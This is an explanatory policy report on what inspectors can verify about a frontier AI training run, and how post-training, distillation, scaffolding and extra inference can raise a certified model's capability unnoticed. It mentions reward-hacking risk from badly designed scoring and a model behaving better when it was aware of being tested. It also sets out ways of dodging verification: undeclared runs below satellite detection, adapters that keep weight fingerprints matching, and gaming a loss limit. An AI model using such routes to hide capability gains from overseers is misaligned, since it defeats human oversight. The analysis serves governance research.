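# Verifying how an AI model is used after its training run has been inspected

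## What does the inspection of a training run certify?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer sets the weights through training, in which software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes it one of the few steps in AI development that outsiders might notice and inspect.

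Several proposals for restraining the race to advanced AI build on that fact. Companies and governments would declare their large training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. Ordinary commercial runs would go ahead, but attempts at superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, would set off an alarm. A certified model is one that inspectors have accepted as commercial. After they leave, its owner can train it further, give it new tools, or use it for in-house AI research, so it matters a good deal what the certificate established.

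### The life of a model

Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computation. The developer gathers trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each one from those before it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training is all the training after pre-training. Some of it is fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt (a rollout), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Along the way, the developer tests the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and looks for dangerous abilities. The scores depend partly on how hard the testers try to draw an ability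 out.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, and it does not change the model's weights. Developers usually run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with.

The developer's own staff are generally the first to use a new model. This internal deployment can start well before release and continue afterwards. Staff might use the model to write billing software or to do capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more capable. With a suitable scaffold, the model can serve as an automated AI researcher, a system that designs, runs and interprets AI experiments with little human help. The developer can release the model to the public through an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer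 may fine-tune the model again or replace its scaffold and keep selling it under the same name, so the product sold in December can differ considerably from the one sold in March.

### The deterrence proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and moving up to strikes on data centres if those failed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The resemblance is loose, because MAIM relies on threats of pre-emption rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), their reply to critics.

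Under the MAIM proposal, the threat of an attack also serves as a way to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the proposal's key sentence, which says that the threat gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Without such measures, states would have to rely on spies to decide whether an attack was justified. The transparency is meant to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely serves consumers. This distinction concerns what people are doing with their computers rather than the kind of model they have, and the same weights could be used for either purpose.

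One proposal is to rely partly on AI for the inspections. An AI inspector would read code and commands on site and report little more than whether the facility was creating a new destabilising model, so the host would not have to show its secrets to foreign officials. The proposal is meant for "the far future", when AI development needs less computation or less centralisation (quoted in Arnold (2025), *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that the tools may arrive only after the critical thresholds have passed. A finding on whether a facility is creating a new model also leaves open what it does with the models it already has.

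That gap matters because the authors most want to deter intelligence recursion, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Hendrycks has given an example of a red line, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which he expects would take months and be visible enough to disrupt. A developer crosses this line by using models it has already trained to do the research. New training runs may well follow, but the record of how it trained the first fleet would look the same whether or not it had crossed the line.

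### Could a rival see enough?

Arnold thinks the scheme depends on observation that neither the United States nor China can carry out. A rival can count chips, computation and data centres, but these are weak guides to progress because a better algorithm can make up for a great deal of hardware. He cites DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025 whose low cost surprised senior American policymakers. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and across many laboratories at once. More spying would also increase the risk of theft, since an agent placed to monitor a rival's research is also well placed to steal it. False alarms and missed advances could both be harmful. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a new model architecture altogether.

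*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a determined intelligence service should be able to find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even after a data centre is found, its power consumption alone cannot show whether it is being used for AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

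Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, says the argument is circular. A state must be able to monitor a red line before it can credibly threaten anyone for crossing it, but the threat was supposed to secure the inspections that would let it monitor the line. The state could avoid this problem by making threats unconnected with AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a rival may misjudge how threatening an AI system is even when the system is developed in the open.

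Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they don't count this against MAIM in particular because any race to superintelligence would have the same problem. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to act, and that a somewhat vague red line can still deter. In response to the circularity objection, they think deterrence can begin with what states can already do alone, because security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for capable states to see inside, and that formal verification can develop from there.

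This is a fair answer to the charge that deterrence creates the danger. It is weaker on whether anyone would see a recursion begin, because months of warning help only a state that has noticed something, and the approach depends on laboratories staying easy to spy on. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that such threats would slow AI development by six months or more at about one in four. He thinks that whether the arrangement then lasted would depend on verification. Both sides therefore end up wanting inspectors, so it matters what inspectors could find out.

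### What an inspector could record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a design in some detail. A verifier checks the computing done by a prover. The prover may want to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant.

At random moments, the firmware on each AI chip briefly freezes the chip and saves the piece of the model's weights then in its memory. It also computes a hash of that piece, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the prover cannot later substitute different data that matches it. The prover keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the prover has to produce a transcript that leads to it. The two parties then establish, without exposing the prover's secrets, that training according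 to the transcript would have produced those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so practical schemes use recomputation, rerunning a sample of the recorded steps and comparing the results. Finally, the verifier tracks chips from the factory onwards, so that the prover cannot train on hardware nobody knows about.

The data is the hardest part of the transcript to trust. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways to prove which data produced a given set of weights. One of their tests detects whether a given example was in the training set by using the fact that models tend to overfit briefly to examples they have just seen. In their experiments, the tests caught every attack known from earlier work, though a well-funded state might invent new ones.

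If all this worked, the file would show the inspector which chips took part, how much computation they did, whether the training text included material such as code for breaking into computers, and what share of the training was reinforcement learning. It would also identify the final weights, and Shavit would let the verifier run benchmarks on them, including some that involve a trial round of fine-tuning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* has a similar list of things that parties could verify now or soon: the amount and location of computing power, where training data came from, and whether a developer followed its safety protocols. The board leaves out the model's inner workings because the methods for reading them are not yet reliable enough to convince another party.

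Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include some audit of declared training runs. Those audits catch false declarations after the fact. But even a true declaration can contain little information about what happens after the run. Shavit's scheme explicitly does not cover fine-tuning existing models or copying finished weights.

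### "Commercial" is a statement about intentions

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Similarly, the same centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, but a sample shows how enriched the uranium is.

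No such measurement can distinguish a commercial model from a destabilising one. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. In the case MAIM is meant to deter, even the code and data may match, and the weights would not show which use the developer intended. A company that wants to sell a good programming assistant trains it on a lot of programming, and as Abecassis points out for MIRI, a model at the frontier of programming probably also brings new abilities relevant to AI research.

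Inspectors could drop the word "commercial" and certify something measurable. One of Shavit's sample rules would cap the benchmark performance of any model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. Testing for compliance would reveal something about the weights, at least on the day of the test and with the scaffold the testers used. But the cap would be hard to set, because one low enough to exclude useful AI research would probably also exclude the coding products that companies most want to sell.

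That leaves the developer's word about its plans. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and two of the obstacles it describes apply fairly well to companies. The people who made a promise can leave or change their minds, and a promise that was easy to keep when the technology was weak may become hard to keep once breaking it offers an enormous advantage. A developer could sincerely call its model commercial in January and find by June that the model's best use is to speed up the company's own research.

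*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, says it is "much easier" to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. A certificate for a training run covers only the creation of the AI.

### An imagined certified model

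Suppose a company declares a training run that uses 15 trillion tokens of text and code to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and the active ones are those used to process any one token. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, so the full file may contain several times as many weights as are active.

By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. That gives 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 would need about 104,000 days. Real training runs fall short of the peak. If the chips average 40 per cent of it, 10,000 of them finish in 26 days and 1,000 in just under nine months. This company has declared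 its run, but a company that wanted to hide one would have some chance of doing so with the smaller cluster, which is a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect.

Shavit estimated the effort needed to catch an undeclared run of almost exactly this size, 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, which by Epoch AI's count is already twice what he assumed.

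Suppose the inspection goes as well as possible. The inspectors' file then records the chips, the dates, the total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, fingerprints of the code and training data, a commitment to the weights as they stood when pre-training ended, and benchmark scores from that week. It also contains a letter in which the company promises to sell the model as an assistant to consumers and businesses, a promise the inspectors have to take on trust.

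## How much can post-training change a certified model, and at what cost?

The imagined company's file holds a commitment to the weights from the end of pre-training. The company has to train this base model further before it can sell it as an assistant, so changed weights are not a sign of cheating. A verifier needs to know how much the extra training could change the model, and whether it would use enough computation for anyone to notice.

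### What each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning resembles pre-training on a small scale. The training software has the model predict the good response in each example one token at a time, and adjusts the weights to make each correct token more probable. This mostly changes the model's habits, such as the format of its answers, the requests it refuses and the tools it uses. It can also teach new material, though the model sometimes gets worse at what it learned before. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 40,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Gemma then did worse across the board on tasks outside mathematics.

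An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a 10,000 by 10,000 block of weights W, the developer trains two thin blocks, B (10,000 by 16) and A (16 by 10,000), and the model then computes with W + BA in place of W. B and A together hold 320,000 numbers, 0.32 per cent of the 100 million in W. Compared with full fine-tuning, adapters save about a third of the arithmetic and a great deal of memory, because training software stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. They also have less room for new material. The developer can keep an adapter in a separate file and load it when needed, so the fingerprint of the original weights would still match the one in the inspectors' file.

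In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a "student" model to reproduce answers, often with working, from a stronger "teacher" model. The 40,000 mathematics solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think this is why the Qwen student forgot less than Gemma did. The owner of a certified model could use it as the student, improving it with answers from a model that no inspector has seen, or as the teacher, using its answers to train a new, undeclared model.

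Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to imitate. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems in every step. A program marked the final answers. The training software compared each attempt's mark with the average for its group of 16, and adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. After 200 steps, the model had made about 1.6 million attempts.

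Since nobody has to demonstrate the skill, the model can end up better than any available example. But the developer needs tasks that a program can score, and if all 16 attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them. The method is also inefficient, because an attempt of 16,000 tokens may produce a single score, whereas in pre-training every token produces a correction.

### The bill for the imagined model

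The certified model has 100 billion active parameters, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and pre-training took 150,000 times as many.

For distillation, suppose the teacher is the same size as the student and writes a billion tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, because there is nothing to correct, and training the student on it takes six more, for a total of eight. Reinforcement learning also takes eight operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes ten million attempts averaging 16,000 tokens, it generates 160 billion tokens, and the total is 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹, or about 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

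| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of pre-training | Time on 100 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 7 years |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% | 25 minutes |
| Distillation | 1 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.009% | 6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 160 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.4% | 37 days |

These times assume that the chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is optimistic for generating text. If they averaged only 10 per cent while the model generated its attempts, the reinforcement learning would take 65 days. The estimates also leave out the extra arithmetic that very long texts require and the compute needed to mark the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts marking as part of the budget, alongside the number and length of the attempts. Marking a hard programming task might involve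 running a long series of tests or using a second model to judge the attempt.

Even so, a hundred chips draw about a hundredth of the power of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. A run of 160 billion tokens is also large by academic standards. Cheng and colleagues used at most 27 billion tokens on a model with 14 billion parameters, which would take the same hundred chips less than a day.

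### Gains measured in extra pre-training

The value of such training is hard to measure, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an enhancement raises the benchmark score of a model trained with an amount of computation C. If training a model to the same score without the enhancement would have taken an amount C′, the gain is C′/C.

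One case in the survey is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much computation as the original training. Learning from a teacher model gave a gain of about 10 with 2.5 per cent as much computation as the original training, and teaching a model to answer questions with a web browser gave at least 13 with 0.01 per cent. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original training.

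These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had low confidence in any single estimate. The gains apply to particular benchmarks, often ones close to the enhancement's intended use. Any commercial assistant already has instruction-following and tool use, so a company couldn't get those gains again. Several of the other enhancements don't change the weights but use more compute for each answer.

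Their advice to regulators has held up better. They suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one, to leave room for later improvements. It is hard for an inspector to decide how wide to make the buffer, and developments over the next three years made it harder.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift around this time from ever larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on models developers already had. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 all resulted from this shift.

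Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a one-off jump as well as the faster trend. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete.

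Leading developers have published little about how much computation they use for reinforcement learning, so the evidence is indirect. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the largest openly described run, which used 100,000 of the study's more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on a model with 8 billion parameters. That is slightly more than the 89,000 GPU-hours in the table above, for a model less than a tenth of the size. If developers scale reinforcement learning in proportion to model size, 1.4 per cent is too low for a leading company.

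Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported this and a remark by his colleague Jared Kaplan that huge amounts of computation still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So training a frontier model may take at most about eleven times as much computation as the imagined company's pre-training, and perhaps much less. How that total divides between pre-training and the rest remains unknown.

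### New skills, or old ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. If so, inspectors could look for these abilities by having the base model try each task a thousand times and checking for rare successes. If training instead creates skills the base model lacked, no test at certification would reveal them.

On mathematics, the evidence mostly favours the first possibility. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models more accurate on the first attempt, but that the original models usually solved more of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. Training had narrowed the range of methods. Over 240 questions, the average number of approaches Qwen took to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

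Other results suggest that training can also add ability. On a puzzle called BoxNet, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's first-attempt success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. An inspector who gave the original model a thousand attempts would have found a good part of the later ability, but not all. Cheng and colleagues also report that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that takes some approach once in 20 attempts has a 44 per cent chance of not taking it in 16.

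In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on human chess games, so they knew everything the models had seen. They then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, this strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but also strengthened some wrong moves.

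Post-training may give a model what is effectively a new ability to complete long tasks by making it reliable at steps it could previously do only occasionally. If a project needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will complete the project once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for an inspector ever to see. Training that makes each step 90 per cent reliable raises the success rate to about 35 per cent, even though the base model could already do every step some of the time. AI research consists of long tasks like this, so a thousand attempts at short tests would probably understate what the certified model could do after further training.

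### A limit on text prediction

How much the base model reveals became a matter of public dispute in late 2026. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published base-model pre-training loss, which AI companies normally keep secret. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability p the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −log p, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, on which a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 2.

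In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques are mostly ways of harnessing what a model gains from learning to predict text. He wants developers to compare perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near 100 per cent, but perplexity remains informative. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

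Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, with perplexity as the suggested measure. The proposal did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty.

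Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. His best evidence sets the losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, here as 机器之心 gives them:

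| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Among OpenAI's models, though, the score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed. The length of task a model can manage doubles with every five points, so task length rose roughly twentyfold. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model. Some of the 22 points come from o3 reasoning for longer on each answer, but reinforcement learning taught it to make use of that extra reasoning.

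Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss by altering the last phase of pre-training so that the loss looked worse without harming the finished product. He also worries that capping pre-training would push developers toward smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe because a badly designed scoring rule can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the ones with larger base models misbehaved less. He calls this result preliminary, and the best-behaved model was also the one most aware that it was being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways of training.

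Pachocki's measure is still useful. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a model's pre-training loss predicted its results after a given amount of reinforcement learning quite well, and a language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Pre-training has also become important again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

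But the chess result depends on both the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning. An inspector who certifies a pre-training run can learn the loss, but the amount of reinforcement learning keeps growing after the inspector has left. Kaplan has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether loss can serve as a limit by itself, and his point about incentives also applies to certificates. If inspectors examine only pre-training, developers have a reason to put their effort into post-training.

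### Where cheapness ends

Small changes to a model take little computation, but large ones may take a lot. Shen and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning added about the same amount to the score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* instead fits a curve that eventually levels off. If the pattern Shen and colleagues found holds, and the imagined company has already used 1.3 × 10²³ operations, it must use 1.3 × 10²⁴ to match the gain from its last tenfold increase. That is 14 per cent of the computation it used for pre-training. The next tenfold increase would take 1.4 times as much computation as pre-training and occupy 10,000 chips for 37 days, in a data centre large enough for satellites to find.

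The best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning also seems to rise as the total computing budget grows. For one small chess model, it rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Nobody has shown that this holds for commercial models, but if it does, the most ambitious post-training should become easier to notice over time.

Post-training may not become much easier to recognise, because more than half the chip time in the slower estimate above goes on generating attempts, which, from outside, looks a lot like serving customers. Once one developer has used a lot of computation to train a skill into a model, others who can obtain that model's answers may be able to distil part of the skill into their own models with a tiny fraction of that computation. Better training methods would also reduce the computation needed. An inspector could reasonably assume that a company with a hundred unmonitored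 chips can specialise a certified model or copy some skills into it, but will struggle to repeat the jump from GPT-4o to o3 from scratch.

### Models that resist further training

Inspectors might certify only models that are hard to retrain. Researchers have tried training models so that they learn a forbidden skill slowly during later fine-tuning, and leaving the relevant material out of pre-training so that there is little for fine-tuning to recover. Either method can make retraining more expensive for someone with a small budget who downloads the weights. The first method has often failed when testers varied the training settings. Leaving material out seems to last longer, but an owner who has the missing material can still train the model on it.

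The approach also works better for some skills than others. A developer can leave out texts on making pathogens and still have a good product. But AI research requires programming, mathematics and experimental design, which the developer can't leave out because they are much of what customers pay for.

The owner of a certified model can always ignore its weights and pre-train a new one, so resistance to post-training can't raise the compute needed to add a skill above what starting again would take. For the imagined company, that upper limit is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, plus the compute for post-training. A defence that raised the requirement close to this limit would be very useful, because inspectors would have a good chance of catching a run that large. Present methods fall far short of that, and without a defence, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 150,000 times less compute than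 pre-training a new model.

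## How much can scaffolding and inference computation add when the weights stay the same?

Even minimal fine-tuning leaves evidence that an inspector can find, either altered weights or a new adapter file. The owner of a certified model can avoid this by keeping the weights the same and running more inference on each problem or using a better scaffold. The weights will still match the fingerprint in the inspectors' file.

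The gains can be large. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 95 per cent with another. The methods that produce such gains are fairly simple, and developers usually combine several.

### Getting more from a fixed model

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. A developer can apply more computation to a hard problem by letting the model write more before it answers, since each step it writes becomes part of the text it works from next. Reasoning models have a setting for this, usually called reasoning effort.

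Tools take over work that a model does slowly or badly in text. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code while it played unfamiliar games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes a maze game with guards in which the model first wrote a program for finding routes. The model then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

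Scaffolding can give a model memory beyond its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. On a long task the scaffold has to drop or condense some text, but it can also save files for the model to consult later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes game-playing agents that keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agents learn about a game as they play it, without being trained on it. A commitment to the weights doesn't cover these files, so a company could spend months after certification building up a library of notes and programs, and an inspector who checked only the weights wouldn't detect it.

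A scaffold can also run several copies of a model as a team. For a different set of puzzles, Frieder had independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then had a "refiner" inspect their solutions and revise the answers. The system scored 87 per cent in a competition that allowed it four small data-centre chips for twelve hours. The score can't be attributed entirely to the scaffold, because one of the two entries he selected for each test used weights he had trained further.

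### Fifty attempts at the same problem

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.05) and makes 50 attempts (k = 50), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. In theory, the repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of at least one success from 5 per cent to about 92 per cent.

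The imagined company's model uses two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 16,000-token attempt takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations and fifty attempts take 1.6 × 10¹⁷. One H100 running at 10 per cent of its peak speed would need 27 minutes to make the fifty attempts. The company couldn't use this much computation on every customer's question, but it could easily do so for problems it cared about. The 10,000 chips that pre-trained the model could make fifty attempts at each of about 540,000 problems a day.

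The formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts, though, because a figure like p = 0.05 is normally an average over many problems. If the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, fifty attempts at each problem will solve 5 per cent of them, the same as one attempt. If it has a 10 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, fifty attempts will solve about half. Repeated attempts tend to fail on the same problems because they come from the same weights.

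The BoxNet results from Cheng and colleagues show how large the error can be. The original Qwen model succeeded on 3.8 per cent of first attempts, so by the formula it should have been practically certain to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. It actually did so 34 per cent of the time.

Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can do this for a formal proof or a program with thorough tests, but many checks are less reliable. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, and a check passes every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 4.75 per cent of all attempts are wrong but pass, so only 51 per cent of the answers that pass are right, and making more attempts doesn't improve that figure. With no check, choosing one of the fifty answers at random is no better than making a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer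 can help, but only if the model's correct answers agree with one another more often than its mistakes do.

A good check helps even more on a long task. In the earlier ten-step project, the untrained model gets each step right a tenth of the time. If the scaffold checks each step and lets the model try it up to fifty times, each step succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time and the whole project succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, after roughly a hundred tries at single steps. Training the model to be 90 per cent reliable at every step gave a project success rate of only 35 per cent.

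Real projects seldom have perfect checks or independent attempts, and some mistakes can't be undone. But the arithmetic shows how a scaffold could let a model finish long projects even when any single attempt seems almost certain to fail.

### The same games with different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test because several groups have run the same model on it with different scaffolds. In each of its turn-based games, the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but not the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. A model gets 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

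ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* defines two scaffolds for the test. The standard scaffold is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it selects. The other, called the provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary from which the model can continue. The adapter does not change the weights, and ARC Prize declares any tools it adds, such as code execution.

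In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard scaffold and 100 per cent with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. It was the first model to reach 100. Other models show similar gaps:

| Model | Games | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, compaction on | 38.3% |
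| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Standard | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Provider adapter | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | Provider adapter | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold that ARC Prize used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction,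 as it does in its own products. The score on the 25 public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

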